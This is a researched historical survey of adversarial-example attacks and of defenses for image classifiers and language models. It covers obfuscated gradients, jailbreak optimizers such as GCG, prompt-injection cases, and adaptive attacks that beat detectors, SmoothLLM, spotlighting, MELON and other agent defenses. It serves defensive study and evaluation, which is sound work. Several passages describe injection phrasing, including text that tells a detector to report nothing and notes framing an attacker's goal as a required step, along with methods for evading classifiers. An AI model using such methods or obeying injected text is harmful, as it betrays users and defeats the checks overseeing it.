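Athalye (2017) replied to Lu and colleagues the following week. *Robust adversarial inputs*, published on OpenAI's website on 17 July, included a picture of a cat that Inception v3, a Google image classifier, classified as a desktop computer. Enlarging an ordinary adversarial example by 0.2% was enough to restore the correct answer, so Lu and colleagues were right about existing attacks. The new picture fooled the classifier across a wide range of sizes, and another version also withstood random rotation, shifting and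 noise.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, explain the method. An ordinary attack looks for an altered image x′ to which the classifier gives a high probability of the wrong label. The new attack maximizes an average:

E[log P(wrong label | t(x′))]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in lighting, and E averages over many of them. A second term keeps the altered image close to the original. At each step, the program samples transformations and adjusts the image to improve the average result across them. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time in a test of 1,000 images, each under 1,000 new random transformations.

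Athalye and colleagues then applied the method to solid objects. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered pattern on its surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 photographs.

These results refuted the idea that changes of viewpoint would protect classifiers in general. But OpenAI's post involved no car, stop sign or printed object, and both it and the turtle experiment attacked classifiers, which label a whole image. A car needs a detector like YOLO, which must also find the object in the scene. The Illinois group made this distinction in October 2017 in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They showed that detectors still recognized another team's signs, which had fooled a classifier looking at cropped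 pictures.

In December 2017, three of the four original researchers fooled detectors themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimized a pattern over frames from several videos of stop signs so that it would work at many distances. It fooled the detector Faster R-CNN and, without further changes, YOLO. The patterns were large and obvious, and they worked much better when pasted into video than when printed. Two of the three printed signs fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which had the most extreme pattern, worked better, possibly helped by poor contrast with a tree behind it.

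The July paper's title claim therefore held for less than a week as a general argument about viewpoints and for five months as a claim about detectors. It has held up better as advice about road safety because, as Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018, anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

### Detectors of adversarial examples

Since classifying adversarial examples correctly was so hard, other researchers tried to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods from the first seven papers on detection, all from the previous year. Using the first seven papers meant they didn't pick the methods that looked weakest.

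Carlini and Wagner first tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples against a strong general attack by someone who doesn't know a detector is present. Six did significantly worse than their designers had believed. They then tailored an attack to each method. Against these attacks, five methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

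One defense trains a second network to detect altered images. On digits, it caught 98% of strong attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner mathematically combined the classifier and the detector into a single network with eleven possible answers, the ten digits and "adversarial." They then ran their usual attack on the combined network, aiming for a wrong digit. The attack succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

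The false positive rate was a problem even without a tailored attack. On color photographs, where the designers hadn't claimed it worked, the method had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of attacks.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner next re-tested defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. Of the dozen papers on defenses accepted that year, they excluded two defenses with mathematical proofs and one claimed to work only if the attacker couldn't see inside the network, leaving nine papers. One of the nine proposed a way of detecting adversarial examples and hadn't presented it as a defense.

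*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* appeared in February 2018, before the conference had taken place. Seven of the nine defenses had the same basic flaw as distillation, in that they made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the network much harder to fool. The paper calls this obfuscated gradients, and describes three ways it happens and an attack for each:

| What the defense does | Why the usual attack fails | How to get around it |
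|---|---|---|
| Processes the image in a way that has no usable gradient, for example by compressing it | The gradient is missing or wrong | Run the defense normally, but substitute a similar function that has a gradient when computing the direction to move |
| Changes the image or network at random | The gradient differs each time | Average the gradient over many random changes, as with the turtle |
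| Runs the image through a long chain of computations | The gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous | Rewrite the problem so that the attack doesn't have to work back through the chain |

The first workaround is simple when the defense tries to clean the image. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, the defended system computes f(g(x)). A good cleaning step barely changes the image, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient as if g did nothing, and use it to adjust x. This gradient is only approximate, but it is good enough over many steps.

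Two months earlier, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had described one set of cleaning methods, including JPEG compression, as quite effective, though their own patterns for fooling detectors could get through them. Against the new attack, the classifier's accuracy with these methods was 0%. Accuracy also fell to 0% with three of the other defenses, and to 5% and 9% with two more. The seventh defense, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. In theory the attack should have reduced that to 0% too, but it worked imperfectly in practice, so the paper counts six complete breaks and one partial one. All the attacks stayed within the threat models the defenses' designers had stated.

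The figure of seven out of nine fairly describes one year's accepted papers of one kind, but it isn't the failure rate of all defenses because it excludes those with proofs. Some of the seven defenses were also meant to be combined with adversarial training, and the figures above are for the new part alone.

The paper lists five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Two of them are a one-step attack that does better than one with many steps, and an attack that doesn't always succeed even with no limit on how much it can change the image. Researchers soon began treating the list as a test that a defense could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defense can avoid all five signs and still appear robust because of obfuscated gradients. The original paper had warned that the signs might not cover every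 case.

### Re-tests in 2020

After 2018, designers of defenses knew they had to test them against adaptive attacks, and many did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen of the newer defenses, from three leading conferences. The designers had all attempted an adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every defense. They chose the thirteen to illustrate a range of strategies, so the result doesn't mean that every defense of the time was broken. But it does show that a designer's own failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that the defense works, perhaps because few people try as hard to break their own work as a rival would.

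No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated." A month later, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein automated a simpler part of the job in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no adjustment by the user and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. One of the attacks doesn't use gradients, so obfuscating gradients doesn't stop it.

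Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. All but one were less robust than their designers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. This result was milder than those of the earlier re-tests, because many of the models were still partly robust. Croce and Hein got it without spending weeks studying each defense, and any of the designers could have run a similar program before publishing.

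AutoAttack still misses some weaknesses. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a program that builds an attack tailored to each defense from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defenses, the program found 3% to 51% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or slightly better on the rest. An AutoAttack score is therefore an upper limit on a model's robustness.

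### Adversarial training that survived

One of the two ICLR defenses without obfuscated gradients was an improved form of Goodfellow's adversarial training, which Aleksander Mądry and colleagues had proposed in June 2017. It solves this problem:

minimize over θ: E[max L(x + δ, y)], with every element of δ between −ε and ε

Here δ is the change to the image. Careful testers try to measure this worst-case error, and training adjusts the network's settings θ to make it as small as possible. In practice, each round of training works as follows:

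1. Take a batch of training images.
2. For each image, take a small step in the direction that increases the error. If any pixel has moved by more than ε, bring it back to the limit.
3. Repeat the second step several times, to get close to the worst permitted change.
4. Adjust the network so that it labels these altered images correctly.

Goodfellow's attack took only one step, so a network could do well by misdirecting that step. An attack that recalculates its direction after every small step is much harder to misdirect. Mądry and colleagues could also make a stronger claim than other designers because they had trained their network against nearly the strongest attack anyone knew how to run.

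The 2018 re-test failed to disprove that claim. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 47% of the images correctly when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 256 levels. The other defense without obfuscated gradients, a related method that needs less computation, classified 15% correctly under a limit half as large.

An attacker could still fool the best defense on more than half the images. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps per image, so training took roughly eight times as long. Their network classified about 87% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95% for an ordinary one. Training against small changes to every pixel also gives only limited protection against other kinds of change, such as large changes to a few pixels.

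Defenses have improved slowly since then. The website RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), already covered more than 120 that year. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% on the same CIFAR-10 test, mainly by using much more computing power and training data. Accuracy had risen 27 percentage points in seven years, more slowly than forecasters had expected, even though the test's pictures are only 32 pixels wide. In a small experiment by the same group, people scored around 90% on images altered within the same limit.

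### Defenses with proofs

The other surviving approach is to prove that no attack up to a certain size can work. In the most widely used method, randomized smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of their labels.

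Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes, no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the winning label gets 90% of the votes, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is 0.64. A cleverer attacker can't get around this, because the formula covers every possible change up to that size. The defender can only estimate p by sampling, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong, but the defender can set that chance in advance.

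The guaranteed distances are small, however. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images against changes of up to 0.5. If an attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over a color image 224 pixels wide and high, each value changes by only about a third of one brightness level out of 255, which nobody could see. The method is also slow because they used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image.

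Both surviving approaches still have problems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, and that the changes covered by certified guarantees are typically smaller than changes people can't see. It concludes that no defense for AI models that handle both images and text yet combines practical robustness, proofs and the ability to scale.

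### AI agents that attack defenses

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 researchers had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses didn't work. Those are a small part of the literature. Academics no longer consider breaking one defense a research contribution, so published attacks tend to cover eight or more at a time. Carlini also co-wrote three of the four main re-tests, those of the ten detectors, the ICLR papers and the thirteen newer defenses. Many defenses may be unbroken only because nobody has attacked them.

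*AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents can break defenses against adversarial examples. An agent gets the paper and code for a defense and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples against it. Scoring only requires counting how many of the resulting images fool the defended classifier.

Carlini and colleagues searched for defenses in nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large online archive over ten years. Software and then manual checks narrowed these to 211 papers with distinct defenses and public code. The researchers could run the code from only 46 of them, since the rest often depended on outdated software. Those 46 papers gave them 51 versions of defenses to attack, and they added 24 more from a Google course in which experts had rewritten known defenses as clean, readable exercises.

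An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the defenses in real research code. Another model broke 21% of the real defenses but only 54% of the exercises. A later version of the paper combined the results of several agents, which together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses. The exercises use the same kinds of defense, so much of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of working with messy, poorly documented code.

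The agents may have read about some of the attacks during training, since researchers had already published successful attacks on several of the defenses. This probably didn't help them much, because an agent's success rate hardly improved even when Carlini and colleagues gave it the paper that explained how to break a defense. A successful attack in the benchmark also doesn't prove that the original defense is broken, because some of the benchmark's implementations are simplified or use suboptimal settings.

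The models behind these scores date from 2024 and 2025. The models of December 2026 are much better at working with large, unfamiliar programs, so agents could probably now score well above 37%. If so, designers could have an agent attack a defense before publishing it, instead of waiting for one of the few people who attack defenses by hand.

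## The first filters against jailbreaks and prompt injection, 2022 to 2025

By 2020, researchers who studied adversarial examples had learned to test a defense with attacks designed to beat it. In 2022, people began attacking language models with ordinary sentences, and most people who proposed defenses over the next three years did not test them this way.

### Why instructions and data mix

Suppose a library uses a language model to summarize the book reviews that readers post on its website. A programmer writes an instruction asking for a two-sentence summary, and the library's software adds the review below it. The software splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. It picks one, adds it to the end and repeats.

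If a reviewer adds a sentence telling the model to recommend the reviewer's own novel, the model receives it in the same list of numbers as the library's instruction. A database parses a parameterized query before the visitor's text arrives, but a language model has no such step. Developers can put special markers around the review and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers are more numbers in the same list, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions. The review also has to affect the answer, because the model is summarizing it.

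Refusal training has a similar weakness. It makes a model likely to refuse certain requests but doesn't guarantee that it will, so a user who rewords a request may still get an answer.

### September 2022

On 11 September 2022, before prompt injection had a name, Riley Goodside posted experiments on Twitter in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and print a joke, and GPT-3 printed the joke. In another version, Goodside tried the simplest fix, adding a warning that the text might contain tricks and an instruction to keep translating, but GPT-3 printed the joke again.

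The programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named it the next day and pointed out the parallel with SQL injection. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) opened with the same comparison that week. Willison's post also collected the first fixes that people suggested:

- Goodside proposed presenting the user's text as a quoted string with escaped quotation marks, much as programmers had done in SQL. Brian Mastenbrook got past this with text that imitated a finished translation and then gave new directions for the next one.
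- Several people proposed using a second AI prompt to detect attacks. Marco Buono showed one failing because the attacker's text also told the detector to report nothing.
- Willison hoped for an equivalent of parameterized queries, in which programmers would send GPT-3 the instruction and the data separately. Niel Thiart replied that one GPT-3 model already accepted them separately, but text in the data field could still take over.

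In April 2023, Willison added a note that this last idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the current design of language models. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) called the second idea one of the most common proposals.

Attacks on a real product began within days. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Users soon got it to accuse a US senator of being a serial killer.

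The next day, Willison (2022) explained in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* why this attack worried him more than SQL injection, which he knew how to prevent. SQL injection comes from syntax mistakes that a programmer can correct, but English has no formal syntax to correct. Anyone who can write a sentence can look for an attack that works, and each new version of a model may have new weaknesses. He also thought a defense that worked 99% of the time would fail, because someone would find the attacks in the remaining 1%.

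Whether stopping 99% of attacks is enough depends on what an attack can do, as it does with spam and phishing. It was probably enough for a bot that could only post embarrassing tweets, but it isn't for an AI agent with access to email or a bank account.

### The advice to use delimiters

In spring 2023, OpenAI and the education company DeepLearning.AI released a video course on writing prompts, presented by Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng. The course recommends putting delimiters, such as a row of backticks, around a user's text as "a helpful technique to try and avoid prompt injections." It explains that with delimiters "the model kind of knows" which text to summarize.

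Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, tried the course's example, and the delimiters worked. They failed when he typed the same delimiters inside the text, just as a quotation mark can end a piece of SQL text early. A program could prevent that by removing delimiters from the user's text or choosing random ones. But Willison's second attack used no delimiters. Like Mastenbrook's, it made the task look finished and then set a new one.

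Quote-doubling had a similar gap for numbers, but programmers could close it by checking for digits. A book review can contain any words, so no comparable check exists for it.

The course claimed only that delimiters help, which may be true. But its explanation misleadingly suggested that the model could reliably detect where the user's text ended.

### Filters for gibberish

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues automated jailbreaking. Their program, GCG, adds a string of about 20 tokens to a forbidden request and adjusts it until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that begins this way usually goes on to give the rest of the answer. GCG uses the model's gradients to find promising replacement tokens, tries 512 substitutions, keeps the best, and repeats this 500 times, which takes about 256,000 queries per string. Strings found on open models often worked on ChatGPT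 too.

The strings were mostly gibberish, so an obvious defense was to block gibberish. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, did this with perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a language model:

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave each token xᵢ after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish might score 5,000. But adding 20 tokens of that gibberish to 180 tokens of text with a perplexity of 20 raises the perplexity of the whole text to only about 35. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a version that checks ten tokens at a time.

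On five small models, at most 1% of the attack strings got past either version. The ten-token version flagged about 9% of ordinary requests. Jain and colleagues considered that too many to block outright and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defenses.

Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack in which GCG had to keep the perplexity low as well. This mostly failed. When they weighted low perplexity heavily, the strings stopped working as jailbreaks. At the highest weight that left the attack effective, only 20% of the strings passed the ten-token filter, or 32% if the strings were shorter. The researchers thought that filters might hold up better for text than they had for images, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole token. They added that better optimizers might change this.

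By October 2023, two groups had published attacks, both called AutoDAN, that produce readable text. The filter therefore lasted about a month against attacks made by optimizers, the only kind Jain and colleagues had included in their study. It never worked against jailbreaks in general, because people had been writing readable ones by hand since before the filter existed.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, used another weakness of these strings, which is that they stop working if someone changes a few characters. SmoothLLM adapts the randomized smoothing used for images:

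1. Make several copies of the prompt, and randomly change a share of the characters in each, such as 10%.
2. Get the model's answer to every copy.
3. Check whether more than half of the answers are harmful.
4. Return one of the answers from the majority.

If each altered copy has a probability α of spoiling the attack, the chance that SmoothLLM stops it with N copies is

Σ (N choose t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

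SmoothLLM runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt through the model and takes a majority vote on whether the attack succeeded. If each copy independently has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, a vote over ten copies blocks it 99.4% of the time. In tests on Vicuna, a small open model, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 98% to below 1%.

SmoothLLM's guarantee, unlike the one for images, covers only attacks that a few typos would spoil, and an attacker can use a different kind. Against PAIR, in which one language model writes persuasive prompts to jailbreak another, SmoothLLM cut the success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which did no better than the ordinary one, but it was a version of GCG, the attack that SmoothLLM handles best. The defense also made the model slightly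 less capable. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### Asking the model to check itself

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) used a second copy of the model to check whether each answer was harmful, and reported that this reduced attack success to "virtually 0."

The claim rests on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models. GPT-3.5 caught 49 of its own 50 harmful answers and flagged none of the harmless ones. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. Llama 2 also caught 98% of its own harmful answers, but it wrongly flagged 9% of its harmless ones when the question came after the answer and 42% when it came before.

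Phute and colleagues couldn't get GCG to work, so they didn't test against it. They also didn't test whether a user could make the model's answer include text that misleads the checker. Buono had fooled a detector in much the same way eleven months earlier.

### Marking, retraining and small detectors

In March 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed spotlighting, a more thorough version of the delimiter idea. One variant replaces every space in the untrusted text with an unusual character and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. They reported that spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%.

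Other researchers retrained the model. Circuit breakers, which Zou and another group of colleagues published in June 2024, disrupt the internal patterns that normally lead to a harmful answer. The designers reported that circuit breakers cut one model's compliance with attacks by about 90%. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) notes that Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler then beat both released models every time, after making three changes to an attack the designers had used. That attack alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so the attacker needs a copy of the model.

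StruQ, short for "structured queries," came closest to what Willison had hoped for in 2022. It puts the instruction and the data in separate marked sections and trains the model to follow only the instruction section. However, the model learns this separation from examples, while a database enforces it.

Companies also sold or gave away detectors, which are classifiers much smaller than the models they protect, trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. They need no access to the main model, so a company can add one in an afternoon.

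### Eight agent defenses

In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues beat all eight defenses for AI agents that they tested, each more than half the time (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). The defenses included delimiters, a perplexity filter, a small detector from the company Protect AI, and a model that checks for attacks.

They assumed an attacker with full access to the agent and the defense, and tailored the attack to both. For detectors, they used GCG to optimize text that would both make the agent obey and avoid detection. Carlini and Wagner had similarly combined a classifier and its detector in 2017. Protect AI's detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% to 10% of the tailored ones. For a defense that paraphrases incoming text, they used text that would become a working attack once paraphrased. One of the AutoDAN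 methods got past the perplexity filter 99% of the time.

The tests used 100 cases and two models that were small for the time, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One of the agents, based on Llama 3, followed only 9% of the original injections with no defense, and over 50% of the tailored ones with a defense. The tailored injections were a much stronger attack, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the defenses made the agent less safe.

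### Twelve defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran a larger test in October 2025, which the USENIX Security conference accepted for 2026. They chose twelve well-known defenses to cover a wide range of techniques:

- **Prompts.** Spotlighting, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text (prompt sandwiching), and RPO, which searches for protective wording.
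- **Training.** Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.
- **Detectors.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while reading the text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions, the text must have caused them.

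The twelve defenses aren't a random sample, so the result isn't a failure rate for defenses in general. The sample also doesn't include larger trained filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack method they thought most likely to work. In the search attack, a language model writes candidate texts, another model scores the results from 1 to 10, and the first model improves on the best ones, for up to 800 queries per case. This attack also had access to the detectors' confidence scores. They also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on its successes, and gave that model the section of each paper that explains the defense. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing power it would take.

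The table shows their results for agents that use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard text from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks. The last column excludes cases where the search failed.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
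| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Several of these defenses barely helped even against the fixed attack. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the model Meta SecAlign let through only 5% of fixed attacks on its own, and adding Spotlighting lowered that to 1%. The search attack succeeded against the combination 99% of the time. MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack on Gemini, but agents using them completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

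The other defenses did no better. Meta SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers and StruQ, and 98% of the time against RPO. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense. With full information, it succeeded 95% of the time by finding text that affects the agent differently when the agent is doing MELON's harmless task.

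Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes and presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete first. A detector that checks only the note has little to distinguish it from a real one, and flagging every such note would also block many real ones.

The defenses did better on GPT-5 Mini, where the fixed attack never worked. The search attack beat that model 75% of the time with no defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expected that more computing power would raise these figures, but they didn't show it.

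They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants, who typed attacks into a web page and watched the agent respond. The search attack succeeded on 69% of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both it and the participants tried, while at least one participant succeeded on each.

That comparison favors people, since hundreds of them may have tried a case that the search attempted once. Of the three participants who tried all 29 cases, the best beat 75% of them and the other two did worse than the search. Most attempts also failed, and against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, fewer than 1% worked. That low rate is some comfort to a company that expects one careless attacker, but a company whose product thousands of people will attack should plan for the 100% rate.

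### What the filters are still good for

Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping detectors as one part of a defense because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Most people who paste a jailbreak from an online forum won't run 800 queries to improve it.

Real attackers also often have less access. Someone who hides instructions in a web page may never learn whether another person's agent obeyed them, let alone see a detector's confidence score. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that defenders of language models should mainly worry about attackers who can't see inside the system and have a limited budget. This argument applies well to a company's private detector but less well to a public product, because an attacker can buy the same product, practice on it, and then use the attack on someone else. The median successful search against an undefended Gemini agent took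 only 13 queries.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had AI attackers try 21 scenarios against leading models of early 2026. The attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first try and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. These rates are much lower than in the 2025 studies, though the attackers had far fewer tries. Attackers succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6 overall, but in one scenario they beat it 60% of the time and its two rivals only 7% of the time.

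Researchers can also rebuild a defense after someone breaks it. JBShield reads a model's internal activity and flags a prompt if it finds signs of both a harmful topic and a jailbreak. Its designers reported that in some settings no attacks got through. Because JBShield requires both signs, Derya and Sunar only had to suppress one. Their attack evaded the detector and jailbroke the model up to 53.4% of the time. They then built a replacement that compares 15 measurements from different parts of the model with those for ordinary prompts. With full knowledge of how the replacement works, their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing.

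This is real progress against GCG-style attacks, the only kind the replacement was designed to stop. But the people who built the replacement also ran the attacks on it. In research on adversarial images, thirteen defenses passed their designers' own adaptive tests, and outsiders then got around all of them.

Training a model to resist injections can also make it worse at harmless tasks. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested small models on 97 harmless agent tasks. After StruQ training, the share of tasks in which a Llama model took a valid first step fell from 97% to 23%, mostly because its output no longer had the right format. A Mistral model trained with SecAlign, a related method, completed 1% of the tasks, down from 51%. But Meta SecAlign, a later version, completed 86%, about the same as a Llama model without this kind of training, so the damage isn't inevitable.

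### Limiting what injected text can do

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, instead assumes that injected text will sometimes fool the model, and limits what happens next. Willison had proposed a simpler version in April 2023, in which one model can use tools and another reads untrusted text.

Suppose a librarian asks an AI agent to find a publisher's latest email and send her colleague Amira the delivery date it mentions. With CaMeL, this happens in four steps:

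1. One model reads the librarian's request, but not the email, and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the date and sends it to Amira.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the date. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks fixed rules, such as which information may go to which people.

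If the email contains hidden instructions to send the publisher a list of members, the second model may treat them as real instructions, but it can't send anything. The program also has no step for sending the list, because the first model wrote it without seeing the email. As with a parameterized query, the steps are fixed before the untrusted text arrives. The email can still supply a false date, which CaMeL would pass on to Amira.

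The protection makes the agent less flexible. If the librarian asks the agent to do whatever the publisher's email requests, the first model can't write the program in advance. Someone also has to write the rules, and people who must approve too many exceptions may stop reading each one. In a revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

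Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their test because their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the scenarios. They added that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. A fair test would need tasks in which the agent has to decide what to do based on what it reads, since those are the hardest for CaMeL to protect.

### The British warning against the SQL comparison

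In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, one of its technical directors. He argues that the comparison Willison and others drew in 2022 is dangerous because it leads security engineers to expect a similar fix. A language model only predicts the next token, so it may never have an equivalent of parameterized queries.

David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy." In security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks it will always be possible to confuse a language model to some extent.

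Developers should therefore assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and limit those tools with ordinary software. David C cites the CaMeL paper as an early example of this approach. He recommends a simpler rule too, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no access to private files. Marking untrusted text is still worth doing because it makes attacks harder. Failed attempts to use tools can also reveal an attacker who is still practicing. But buyers should distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

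Current models have no built-in boundary, but the argument doesn't rule out training a reliable one. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix. The evidence up to 2025 supports that assessment, since every trained boundary that Nasr and colleagues tested failed.

David C is less convincing about SQL injection. The post says it is now rare in websites after a decade of breaches led to better defaults, but MITRE ranked it second among dangerous software weaknesses that same year. If programmers still make that mistake 27 years after the *Phrack* article, even though a good fix has existed for most of that time, the wave of prompt injection breaches that David C fears could last even longer.

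## Trained guard classifiers on deployed models, 2025 to 2026

Some AI companies train large guard classifiers to protect their own products. These separate models check a language model's inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. Nasr and colleagues didn't attack these classifiers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in February 2025, are among the best documented.

These classifiers are narrower in scope than most earlier filters. The first ones covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model's help could contribute to mass deaths. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anyone trying to make one of these weapons needs answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them isn't much use.

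### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company builds them:

1. Researchers write a constitution, which is a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. Claude uses the list to write a large number of sample requests and answers of every kind.
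3. The researchers add variety by translating the samples into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the model's answer. To reduce false positives, the training also includes harmless requests from a contractor.

An attacker therefore has to get past two checks. Both the request and the answer have to look harmless, and the answer must still contain the forbidden information.

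Written rules also make the system easy to update. Researchers can respond to a new attack by changing the rules and generating new examples, instead of waiting to collect real ones. This makes frequent retraining easier, and frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective for spam filters.

### The February 2025 results

Anthropic reported results for two versions of the system. For the early version, it offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a single method that would make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But this version refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power.

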